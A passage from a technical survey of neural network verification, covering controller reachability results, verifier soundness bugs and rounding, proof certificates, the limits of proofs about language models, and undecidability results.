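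| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 8 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft limits its speed while docking | not proved | – | – | not proved |
| Pendulum stays within an angle | proved, 4 s | proved, 0.6 s | violated | proved, 4 s |

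The two robot controllers do the same task, but developers trained one on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster, so training can make proofs easier here too.

The calculated sets are slightly too large, and the excess can grow at each step. In the docking task, simulated runs appeared stable, but CORA's sets grew too large to prove anything. CROWN-Reach handled the quadrotor by dividing its starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of the six quantities that vary.

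The controllers are far smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can analyse in isolation, with none having more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. The proofs cover only short periods, such as 5 seconds for the car and the quadrotor. The tools settled essentially the same questions as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

### When the model is wrong

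All these proofs start from equations for the machine, and a correct proof doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave if the equations are wrong. The Lyapunov proof, for example, assumes that the cart follows x′ = x + u. If the motor is five times as strong as this equation assumes, a cart 0.2 metres to the right of the target moves 0.5 metres and ends up 0.3 metres to the left. The next step takes it to 0.45 metres right of the target, and it swings further out each time.

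The pendulum in the table shows that smaller differences matter too. Three tools modelled a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and proved the property. The fourth, immrax, modelled one that reacts continuously, and found a run that breaks the property. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had noted the same disagreement a year earlier in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. Both results can be correct because they concern different models, so an engineer has to decide which model describes the actual pendulum.

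Safety in the competition's aircraft task depends on how the pilot is assumed to accelerate. The controller is a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. In one case, the pilot is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards an aircraft about 130 feet below. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically if the pilot always chooses the middle one of the permitted accelerations. The aircraft do not stay that far apart if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

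One reply to the objection is to include the error in the model. Suppose an unknown disturbance w of up to 0.1 metres affects the cart at every step, so that x′ = x + u + w. The next distance is then at most |x|/2 + 0.1, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.2. The cart therefore provably closes in on the zone within 0.2 metres of the target and never leaves it once inside. This guarantee is weaker, but it covers every motor, slope or gust whose effect stays within the 0.1-metre limit.

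Someone still has to justify the bound by measurement, and its exact form matters. The competition's unicycle task includes an acceleration error of up to 0.0001. JuliaReach treated this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

The other reply is *run-time monitoring*. Ammann proposes checking during operation whether a system's observations are consistent with the mathematical model. For the cart, a monitor would compare each new position with the predicted one and raise an alarm if they differ by more than 0.1 metres. If the cart has the overpowered motor and starts at 0.2 metres, the model predicts a position 0.1 metres to the right, but the cart arrives 0.3 metres to the left, so the alarm sounds after one step.

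The two replies work well together, since the monitor tests the assumption that the proof depends on. But the monitor raises an alarm only after the assumption has failed, and something else must then bring the machine to safety. That may be easy for a cart but impossible for an aircraft seconds from a collision. The monitor also relies on its own sensors, and it cannot detect a mistake in the verifier that produced the proof.

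## 2017 to 2026: errors in verifiers, and proofs that can be checked separately

A neural network verifier is a complicated program written for speed. Even if its method is sound in theory, the program can report a false property as proved. The two main causes are programming mistakes and rounding.

### Programming mistakes

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, found a mistake in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The mistake was in its handling of average pooling, in which a network slides a window across an image and replaces the numbers inside it with their average. For a row of five numbers and a window of three, moving the window one place at a time gives three averages, while moving it three places at a time gives one. auto_LiRPA calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so for networks that used a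 different step, it gave wrong bounds without warning.

Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers on one such network, using nine properties for which they knew a counterexample. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported all nine as proved when splitting on units. Competition organisers usually look for errors by comparing the verdicts of different tools, but these two agreed because they shared faulty code. The developers have since fixed it.

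In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex, reported a proof for every question about vision transformers, but the organisers later found these results unsound. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same version on 20 false properties of small transformers, it "proved" 19 of them. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its connection to Gurobi, the commercial optimiser, but the exact cause is unknown.

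### Rounding

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a network recommends a turn if the sum of three numbers exceeds 100.5. If the numbers are 100, 0.4 and 0.4, the exact sum is 100.8, so the network should recommend a turn.

- Adding from left to right, the computer rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again, so there is no turn.
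- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8. The computer then rounds 100.8 to 101 and recommends a turn.

A proof that the network recommends a turn here holds in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that adds from left to right.

Real networks often use about seven significant digits, so the rounding errors are much smaller. But a network may perform millions of additions, and different chips and software libraries do them in different orders. The errors matter only for inputs that produce two almost equal scores, and an attacker can search for those inputs. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found verified networks that violated the proved property when they were run.

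Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that rounding in the verifier's own calculations can also make its results unreliable. A tool can keep its bounds valid by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for rounded arithmetic on CPUs, but the leading tools get much of their speed from GPUs.

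A verifier that handles its own rounding carefully can still miss the effects of rounding in the deployed network. One solution is to prove that the correct label's score leads by at least some margin, such as 0.01. If rounding in the deployed network always changes the lead by less than that, the network gives the same label regardless of the order of its additions.

### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

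VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a tool scores higher on average by reporting "unknown" when its verdict has less than about a 94% chance of being correct.

When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. Rounding complicates this check too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed a limit by no more than a small tolerance. For example, the absolute-value network's output is at most 1 for inputs from −1 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 1.00005 would count as a counterexample to this true specification, although it is outside the permitted range. A tool that proved the specification and a tool that reported a violation could then both be judged correct.

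In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. They then ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software and checked the output:

| Output of the organisers' run | Tool that reported the violation | Tools that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the specification | gains 10 | lose 150 |
| Falls short of breaking it by at most 0.0001 | gains 10 | no penalty |
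| Falls short by more than 0.0001 | loses 150 | no penalty |

In the middle case, two tools can still earn full points for opposite verdicts. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so a borderline counterexample might get a different result on another system.

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
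|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, mainly sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | slanted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | generated road images |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's total is misleading. Its developer submitted an unfinished version, and a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples Agate wrote out. It received 661 penalties on the sentence classifiers, where other tools found 662 genuine violations, so it probably detected real violations but recorded them wrongly. That is much less dangerous than reporting false proofs. The published totals do not separate these two kinds of error for the other tools.

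On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for correct answers and lost 12,900 in penalties for its 86 errors, so its score for that benchmark was zero. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

A tool can also avoid penalties without proving anything. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the specification. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs. Most of those verdicts are probably right, but readers cannot tell from a verdict alone whether a tool proved the property or only failed to find a counterexample.

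ACT's results on the vision transformers are harder to judge. It reported proofs for all 200 questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This is surprising because on the CIFAR-100 classifiers ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT received full points. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Marabou's false results in 2023 were on the same benchmark. ACT's 200 results may be correct, but the competition did not establish that they are.

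### Tests with known answers

One way to catch false proofs is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. For SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with hidden counterexamples. They chose an input near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin, while also training it to label the surrounding inputs correctly, using adversarial examples from the latest 300 rounds of training.

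They then attacked each finished network from 1,000 starting points, with 5,000 steps from each, and ran a second set of attacks. They kept only the planted counterexamples that every attack had missed, which left 206 across 26 networks. In the two networks they measured, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly labelled input, on a scale from −1 to 1. The benchmark also includes questions without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

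A tool that reports "proved" for a question with a hidden counterexample has a bug. The networks have at most 75 inputs, because tools would often run out of time on larger ones before revealing any mistake. α,β-CROWN's only recorded error in 2026 came on a version of SoundnessBench that its own team had proposed.

The SAT ReLU benchmark uses the encoding of logic puzzles described earlier. Its 50 puzzles with a solution become false specifications, and its 50 without one become true specifications. Four tools answered all 100 questions correctly, including NeuralSAT, which made 94 errors elsewhere. A perfect score on one kind of network is therefore weak evidence about other kinds.

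### Proofs that a separate program can check

Benchmarks test a tool in general, but a user needs to know whether one particular verdict is right. The user can check a counterexample, but a "proved" verdict usually comes with nothing to check. Proving that the verifier has no bugs is rarely feasible, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, because verifiers are complex and optimised for speed. Instead, the verifier can produce a certificate that a much simpler program, the *proof checker*, can inspect. If the checker is correct and the certificate covers every step, a bug in the verifier cannot lead the user to accept a false result.

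Isac and colleagues added the first such feature for neural networks to Marabou. The certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases, with a short proof for each final case. Take the earlier proof that the absolute-value network's output y cannot reach 1.1 for x from −1 to 1, and call the hidden outputs f₁ and f₂. A counterexample would need y to be at least 1.1, and the certificate rules this out in four cases:

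| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Combined equation | Smallest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | y − x − f₂ = 0 | 1.1 − 1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| off | on | y + x − f₁ = 0 | 1.1 − 1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| on | on | y = 0 | 1.1 |
| off | off | y − f₁ − f₂ = 0 | 1.1 − 0 − 0 = 1.1 |

In every case the left-hand side would have to be 0 but is always larger, so no counterexample exists. The first equation is the sum of two others, y − f₁ − f₂ = 0 and f₁ − x = 0. The certificate contains only the number to multiply each original equation by before adding them, which here is 1 for both. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints like these have no solution. The verifier may take a long time to find the cases and multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

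The checker must also confirm that the certificate is for the right network and specification, and that every split includes both the "on" and "off" cases. Otherwise a faulty verifier could omit the case that contains the counterexample.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that verifiers also deduce tighter limits during verification, which the certificate records as lemmas. For example, a ReLU's output is never less than its input, so if the output is at most 5, the input is too. The checker accepts a lemma only if it follows from a fixed list of such rules.

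### Results and costs

Isac and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties each. Marabou reported 113 of the 180 properties as proved, and the certificates contained more than 1.46 million final cases. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, spread across 16 of the 113 proofs. The researchers passed all 77 to cvc5, a general logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one in less than 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, although some of its certificates were faulty.

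Recording the proofs added only 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than finding them. However, the researchers had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record their steps, and the 5.7% may not include the resulting slowdown.

A more basic problem is the certificate's size, which grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. There is probably no method that always produces short proofs, because its existence would settle a major open problem in complexity theory in the opposite way from what most computer scientists expect.

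The checker must also be trustworthy. Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou itself. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes work on a checker that is proved correct. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write in *PICID* that they know of only one formally verified checker for such proofs. That checker does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, so it works only for small networks. NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but its checker uses rounded arithmetic, so it could make the kind of error it is meant to catch.

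PICID combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers. Carcara, an independent program, checks the proofs with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID, and other projects use it. PICID works backwards through each proof and removes lemmas that the conclusion does not depend on.

More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID tests each step before writing it down and leaves a labelled gap if the test fails, so a user can see which parts of a proof still need support. PICID gave one wrong verdict, but the proof for it marked the steps that might have caused the error, which a plain "proved" would not have done.

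These certificates do not cover the preprocessing that simplifies the network before the search begins, so a mistake there could produce a valid proof about the wrong problem. They also describe the network in exact arithmetic, so a valid proof does not rule out errors caused by rounding when the network runs.

Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. Only a few verifiers can currently produce proofs, and those proofs differ in format and level of detail. The fast approximate methods that help tools win are harder to document step by step. Requiring proofs now would exclude most entrants and make some of the remaining tools much slower.

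## 2020 to 2026: what can be proved about language models

A *language model* splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each token is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model is a neural network, so a verifier could in principle prove things about it, but someone first has to write a formal specification of what to prove. "The answer is true" and "the answer is harmless" have no agreed formal definition. A specification could forbid a list of words, but an answer can be harmful without using any of them.

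Narrow requirements are hard to formalise too. EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that users can ask this in an almost unlimited number of ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?" A complete specification would have to define the set of all such questions. Researchers have therefore proved much more limited statements, usually about small models or small parts of larger ones.

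### Bounds through attention

Most language models are *transformers*, which represent each token by a list of numbers, its *vector*. In an *attention* layer, each token collects information from other tokens in four steps:

1. The layer computes a *query* vector for the token, and a *key* and a *value* vector for every token it can read.
2. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score.
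3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The output is the average of the values, using these weights.

Steps 2 and 4 each multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, which is why straight-line bounds are looser here than for ReLUs. Suppose the query is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the key is −x. The score is −x², so it never exceeds 0. A verifier that treats the query q and the key k as separate variables can use either of two flat upper bounds:

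qk ≤ 1 + q − k

qk ≤ 1 − q + k

With q = x and k = −x, these become 1 + 2x and 1 − 2x, and each can reach 3. Their average is 1 for every x, which is better but still above the true maximum of 0.

The previous leading method always used the same one of the two bounds. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix them. Any mixture is a valid bound, so their tool can search for a good proportion for each product, much as other tools search for good slopes for the lines below a ReLU.

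The tests covered ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language-processing network with four layers. In each of 1,400 tasks, the tool searched for the largest distance one word's vector could move with the label provably unchanged. Mixing made little difference with one layer, but with six it increased the provable distance by up to 3.6 times. Each proof concerns one word in one review and covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within the proved distance. The models tested only label text and do not generate it.

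Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that does write text. It has about 124 million parameters and 144 *attention heads*, each carrying out the four steps above with its own parameters. Ataei analysed one head at a time, asking how far its output could move in a chosen direction if its input vectors changed slightly.

A program can compute the exact worst case efficiently if the query is fixed. The problem becomes NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can also vary and each vector ranges over a box. The difficulty therefore comes from multiplying the query by the keys rather than from softmax.

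Ataei's method keeps track of how the products depend on one another, where CROWN bounds each operation separately. The table gives the typical overestimate for heads reading five tokens, as a percentage of the range over which the output can really move:

| Allowed change to each vector, relative to its length | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 1.9% |
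| 0.5% | 63.6% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

The new method gave tighter bounds in every case, but it typically took 22 seconds per head, compared with 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN. With 13 tokens it took more than six minutes.

Bounding terms separately also gives loose limits, because it adds up worst cases that cannot happen together. If x² + y² is at most 1, then x² and y² can each reach 1, but a verifier that adds their separate limits gets 2. The gap can be far larger in GPT-2 small, which uses vectors of 768 numbers. Ataei studied one of the model's 12 successive blocks and isolated the part of its effect that a linear formula cannot capture. For that part, the sum of the separate worst cases was typically 140 times the true maximum, and CROWN's limits were even looser.

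These results limit the output of one head when the vectors it reads change slightly. They do not establish which token GPT-2 will produce.

### Boxes of vectors and sets of sentences

Another approach is to verify a small filter that screens messages before they reach a language model. The safeNLP benchmark, which supplied the 1,080 sentence-classifier questions in the 2026 competition, contains two such filters. One recognises questions about whether the chatbot is a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark's designers built the specifications:

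1. They took a sentence of the kind that the filter should recognise.
2. Programs produced variations with the same meaning, by introducing typing errors, changing words or asking a language model to rephrase the sentence.
3. Sentence-BERT, a separate neural network, converted each variation into a vector. The benchmark uses vectors of 30 numbers.
4. The designers drew the smallest box that contains all these vectors. The specification requires the filter to recognise every point in the box.

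Each filter has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, for a total of about 4,200 parameters. The leading tools proved 418 of the specifications and disproved the rest. The proofs take the vectors as given, so they do not cover Sentence-BERT or the language model behind the filter.

A box contains infinitely many vectors, but hardly any of them correspond to a sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the *embedding gap*. Because of this gap, a proof may cover almost no sentences that a user could type, and a counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces.

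To measure the gap, Casadio and colleagues drew different kinds of boxes around their training sentences and tried to verify a filter on each box. They then generated new variations of the sentences, 144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones, and counted how many fell inside any of the boxes.

| Boxes | Robot: boxes proved | Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
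|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes 0.01 wide | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes 0.1 wide | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variations of a sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

Verifiers proved the smallest cubes most often, but the medical ones contained only ten of the 11,209 new sentences. Boxes fitted to real variations were a better compromise. When the researchers also trained the filters on difficult points inside these boxes, verifiers could prove up to 46% of the boxes for robot questions and up to 83% for medical ones.

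A box can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. A language model asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's vector lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it.

### Certificates against edits to a prompt

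A guarantee can avoid the embedding gap by covering a set of texts directly. If each of ten words in a prompt can be kept or replaced with one of five synonyms, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. A program could run a small filter on all of them, but it could not do the same with a large model for every message.

Some kinds of edit can be checked with much less computation. Suppose a filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker tries to evade it by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. A defence called *erase-and-check* runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request, which the filter flags, so the attack must fail. The proof holds for a filter of any size because it does not depend on how the filter works.

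The guarantee requires much more computation when the attacker may insert tokens anywhere. If the attacked prompt has 100 tokens and any 20 of them may be the attacker's, the filter must check more than 10²⁰ versions. Each extra version is also another chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt. The theorem doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter fails to flag even without inserted tokens, or attackers who reword the whole request.

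Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over altered copies, can also certify a filter. For text, the program hides each word with 90% probability instead of adding noise. Suppose 75% of the copies get the label "harmful", and an attacker then replaces two words. Both words are hidden in 0.9², or 81%, of the copies, so the attack can affect at most 19%, and at least 56% still get the label "harmful". With three replaced words, the guaranteed share falls to about 48%, which is no longer a majority. The filter must therefore recognise harmful prompts with most of their words missing, which is difficult when the harm depends on one or two words.

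Some certificates cover random changes instead of attacks. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) reduce the average shift that rewording causes in a model's internal outputs, and derive a certificate against random variations of a prompt. This is useful when ordinary users phrase the same question differently, but it gives less protection against an attacker, who can search for the rare wording that fails.

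An unchanged answer is not always correct either. The answer to "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of water?" may have to change if "water" becomes "wine". *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models of the time on programming tasks. Reversing a condition or changing a unit can alter what the program should do, but fewer than half of the models adapted to such edits. When the researchers deleted 90% of a prompt's tokens, about 85% of the generated programs still passed the original tests. Failure to adapt would count as success under a certificate that covers every one-word edit, so somebody has to decide which edits preserve the meaning.

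### Proofs based on how a network works

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain what a trained network computes. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas a robustness proof covers only inputs close to a given one.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and 8,320 parameters. The task has an exact specification and only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. On average, the models answered 99.92% of these inputs correctly.

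The model copies the number that receives the most attention. The attention a number receives is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value. For the input 40, 38, 12, 5, the number 40 gets about 92% of the attention.

Without an explanation of how the model works, the shortest argument is to run it on every input, which gives its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. A second strategy uses the fact that a number's position hardly matters, and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). After an allowance for order, the model does no worse on an ordinary sequence than on the worst of the simple sequences made from the same numbers. Other strategies give still shorter arguments by using more of the explanation, and don't check even these simple sequences individually.

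| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and proves an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. The third cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the proved accuracy by 25 points. Among the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, some cruder ones proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

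The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they rely on an incomplete explanation of the network. The unexplained parts look like small random noise, but a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. If 100 unexplained terms are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum is typically about 0.1 in magnitude, but the worst case is 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models.

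Their results also suggest a test for explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of similar length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends testing explanations with compact proofs because explanations do better on this test when they are accurate and simple.

Later researchers obtained useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck is that people still write these proofs by hand. It proposes training a *crosscoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and then using a standard procedure, which does not exist yet, to turn any crosscoder into a proof. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs still work only on small models.

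For larger models, interpretability researchers often study a simpler stand-in. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, reconstructs the numbers inside a layer from a few active features, each with a label such as "pathogen". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a neural network verifier to bound how far such stand-ins can differ from the layers of GPT-2 when words are replaced with synonyms.

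The verifier could not handle the whole of GPT-2, so the researchers checked each layer separately. For each layer, they ran the model on altered sentences and drew a region around the resulting vectors. The proofs cover that region, but a permitted change to the sentence might produce a vector outside it.

The differences were large, especially in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder on the verifier's bounds reduced its proved maximum error by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since it changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences after a single synonym replacement. An auditor who relied on the feature labels could therefore miss a dangerous request after a small change in wording.

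### Checking answers against written rules

Language models are also used together with knowledge bases. Experts or a language model write an organisation's rules in logic. When a language model answers a question, a translation step turns the answer into logic, and a solver checks it against the rules. The solver does not analyse the network, so the size of the language model does not matter.

Suppose a company's rule is that employees may take parental leave if, and only if, they work full time and have completed at least 12 months of service. In logic:

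Entitled ↔ (FullTime ∧ months ≥ 12)

An employee writes, "I work full time and have been here for ten months. Can I take parental leave?" The chatbot answers yes. The translation step records the facts FullTime and months = 10, and the claim Entitled. The solver then tests whether the rule and the facts can all be true when the claim is true, and whether they can all be true when the claim is false.

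| Facts | Can "entitled" be true? | Can "not entitled" be true? | Verdict on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, 10 months | no | yes | contradicts the rule |
| Full time, 14 months | yes | no | follows from the rule |
| 14 months, hours not stated | yes | yes | undecided |

Description-logic reasoners also use the second test to check entailment. Both tests are necessary because contradictory rules entail every conclusion. If another rule denied leave to everyone in the employee's department, a tool that ran only the second test would report that both "yes" and "no" follow for someone with 14 months of full-time service.

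For rules like this one the question is decidable, and a sound solver's verdict is correct for the formulas it receives. The guarantee does not extend to the translation, which can fail in several ways:

- **The facts.** An employee writes, "I have been here for ten months, after six months as an intern." The translation records months = 16, and the solver correctly derives that the employee is entitled. If the company does not count internships, the answer is wrong.
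- **The rule.** Someone writes "if" instead of "if and only if". The formula then no longer excludes anyone, so the chatbot's wrong answer to the employee with ten months of service becomes "undecided".
- **A boundary.** Someone writes months > 12 instead of months ≥ 12. The verdict changes only for full-time employees with exactly 12 months of service, so tests with 10 and 14 months would not reveal the mistake.

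Amazon sells a version of this method, called Automated Reasoning checks, through Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents for finance, outlines the technique behind these checks. A language model translates a policy document into rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. Each rule has a formal version and one in ordinary language. A personnel manager who cannot read logic can therefore review the rules, but may miss a mistake that appears only in the formal version.

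Any accuracy figure for such a service is measured by testing rather than proved. It depends on how often the translation was right for the test questions, and accuracy may be lower for a company whose rules or employees use less familiar wording.

Researchers are trying to make the translation more reliable. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reviews several systems, including some that use a solver's feedback to correct an answer or a formula. It also describes *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which trains a model to detect wrong translations that still produce the right verdict, as the boundary mistake does for most employees. The detector may catch many errors, but it is a learned model, so passing its check is evidence, not proof, that a translation is correct.

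There is less to translate when an AI agent acts instead of writing prose. *LEANGUARD* checks these agents' *tool calls*, which are structured requests to other programs. A request to approve 16 weeks of leave for employee 4127 already has a precise form, and a checker can look up the employee's hours and length of service in the personnel records instead of extracting them from a conversation. The company still has to translate the leave rule correctly, but only once for each version of the rule, and people can review the translation before any agent uses it.

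## Impossibility theorems about verifying AI, and what they rule out

The proofs in the previous section cover small language models, parts of larger ones, or programs placed around them. Several recent papers argue that better tools will never extend these proofs to a general guarantee that an AI system is safe, because such a guarantee is mathematically impossible. Most of these arguments build on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

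### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about what a program does, for example whether it ever prints the administrator's password. A behavioural property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial behavioural property for every program. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

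The proof relies on the halting problem. Turing had shown that no algorithm can always determine whether a program M stops on an input w. (Otherwise, someone could write a program that runs this algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.) Now suppose that a verifier could decide, for every program, whether it ever prints the password. To find out whether M stops on w, we could give the verifier a new program with two steps:

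1. Run M on w without printing anything.
2. If that run ends, print the password.

The new program prints the password exactly when M stops on w. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists. The same argument works for another property if step 2 instead runs a program that differs in that property from one that runs forever without output.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs and methods for restricted classes of programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a proof of the conjecture would also prove the program safe. The theorem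 also allows tools that accept any program but sometimes answer "unknown".

Some papers draw broader conclusions from such results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites them to support its title, but accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. Neither argument rules out designing a particular system so that its developers can prove the properties they need.

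### Finite networks and unlimited agents

A network with fixed parameters, inputs of limited length and numbers of limited precision is a finite object. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program could check all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits, so verification is decidable. But checking every input is impractical. A language model with 50,000 different tokens that accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts. Better methods avoid listing them all, but probably not for every network, because verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks.

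*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. It examines whether an algorithm can always determine if a given transformer accepts at least one text. The answer depends on what is limited.

| Length of the text | Precision of the numbers | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | unlimited, or growing with the text | no |
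| limited | any | yes, but at least as hard as 3-SAT |
| unlimited | fixed | yes, but some cases take exponential time |

The last row holds even though there are infinitely many texts, because a transformer with a fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many positions in a text, so the codes for positions must repeat. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that answering the same question can require an exponential amount of memory for the fixed-precision transformers they studied.

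An AI agent combines a network with other software, such as a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it keep notes in a file of unlimited size. If the model can follow a simple table of instructions, this agent can imitate any Turing machine, so Rice's theorem applies to it. A tool that runs code has a similar effect, because the agent's behaviour then includes that of any program it writes. Melo and colleagues note that limiting the total number of steps makes the question decidable again. Real computers also have limited memory, but even one megabit has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, too many to check one by one.

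### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

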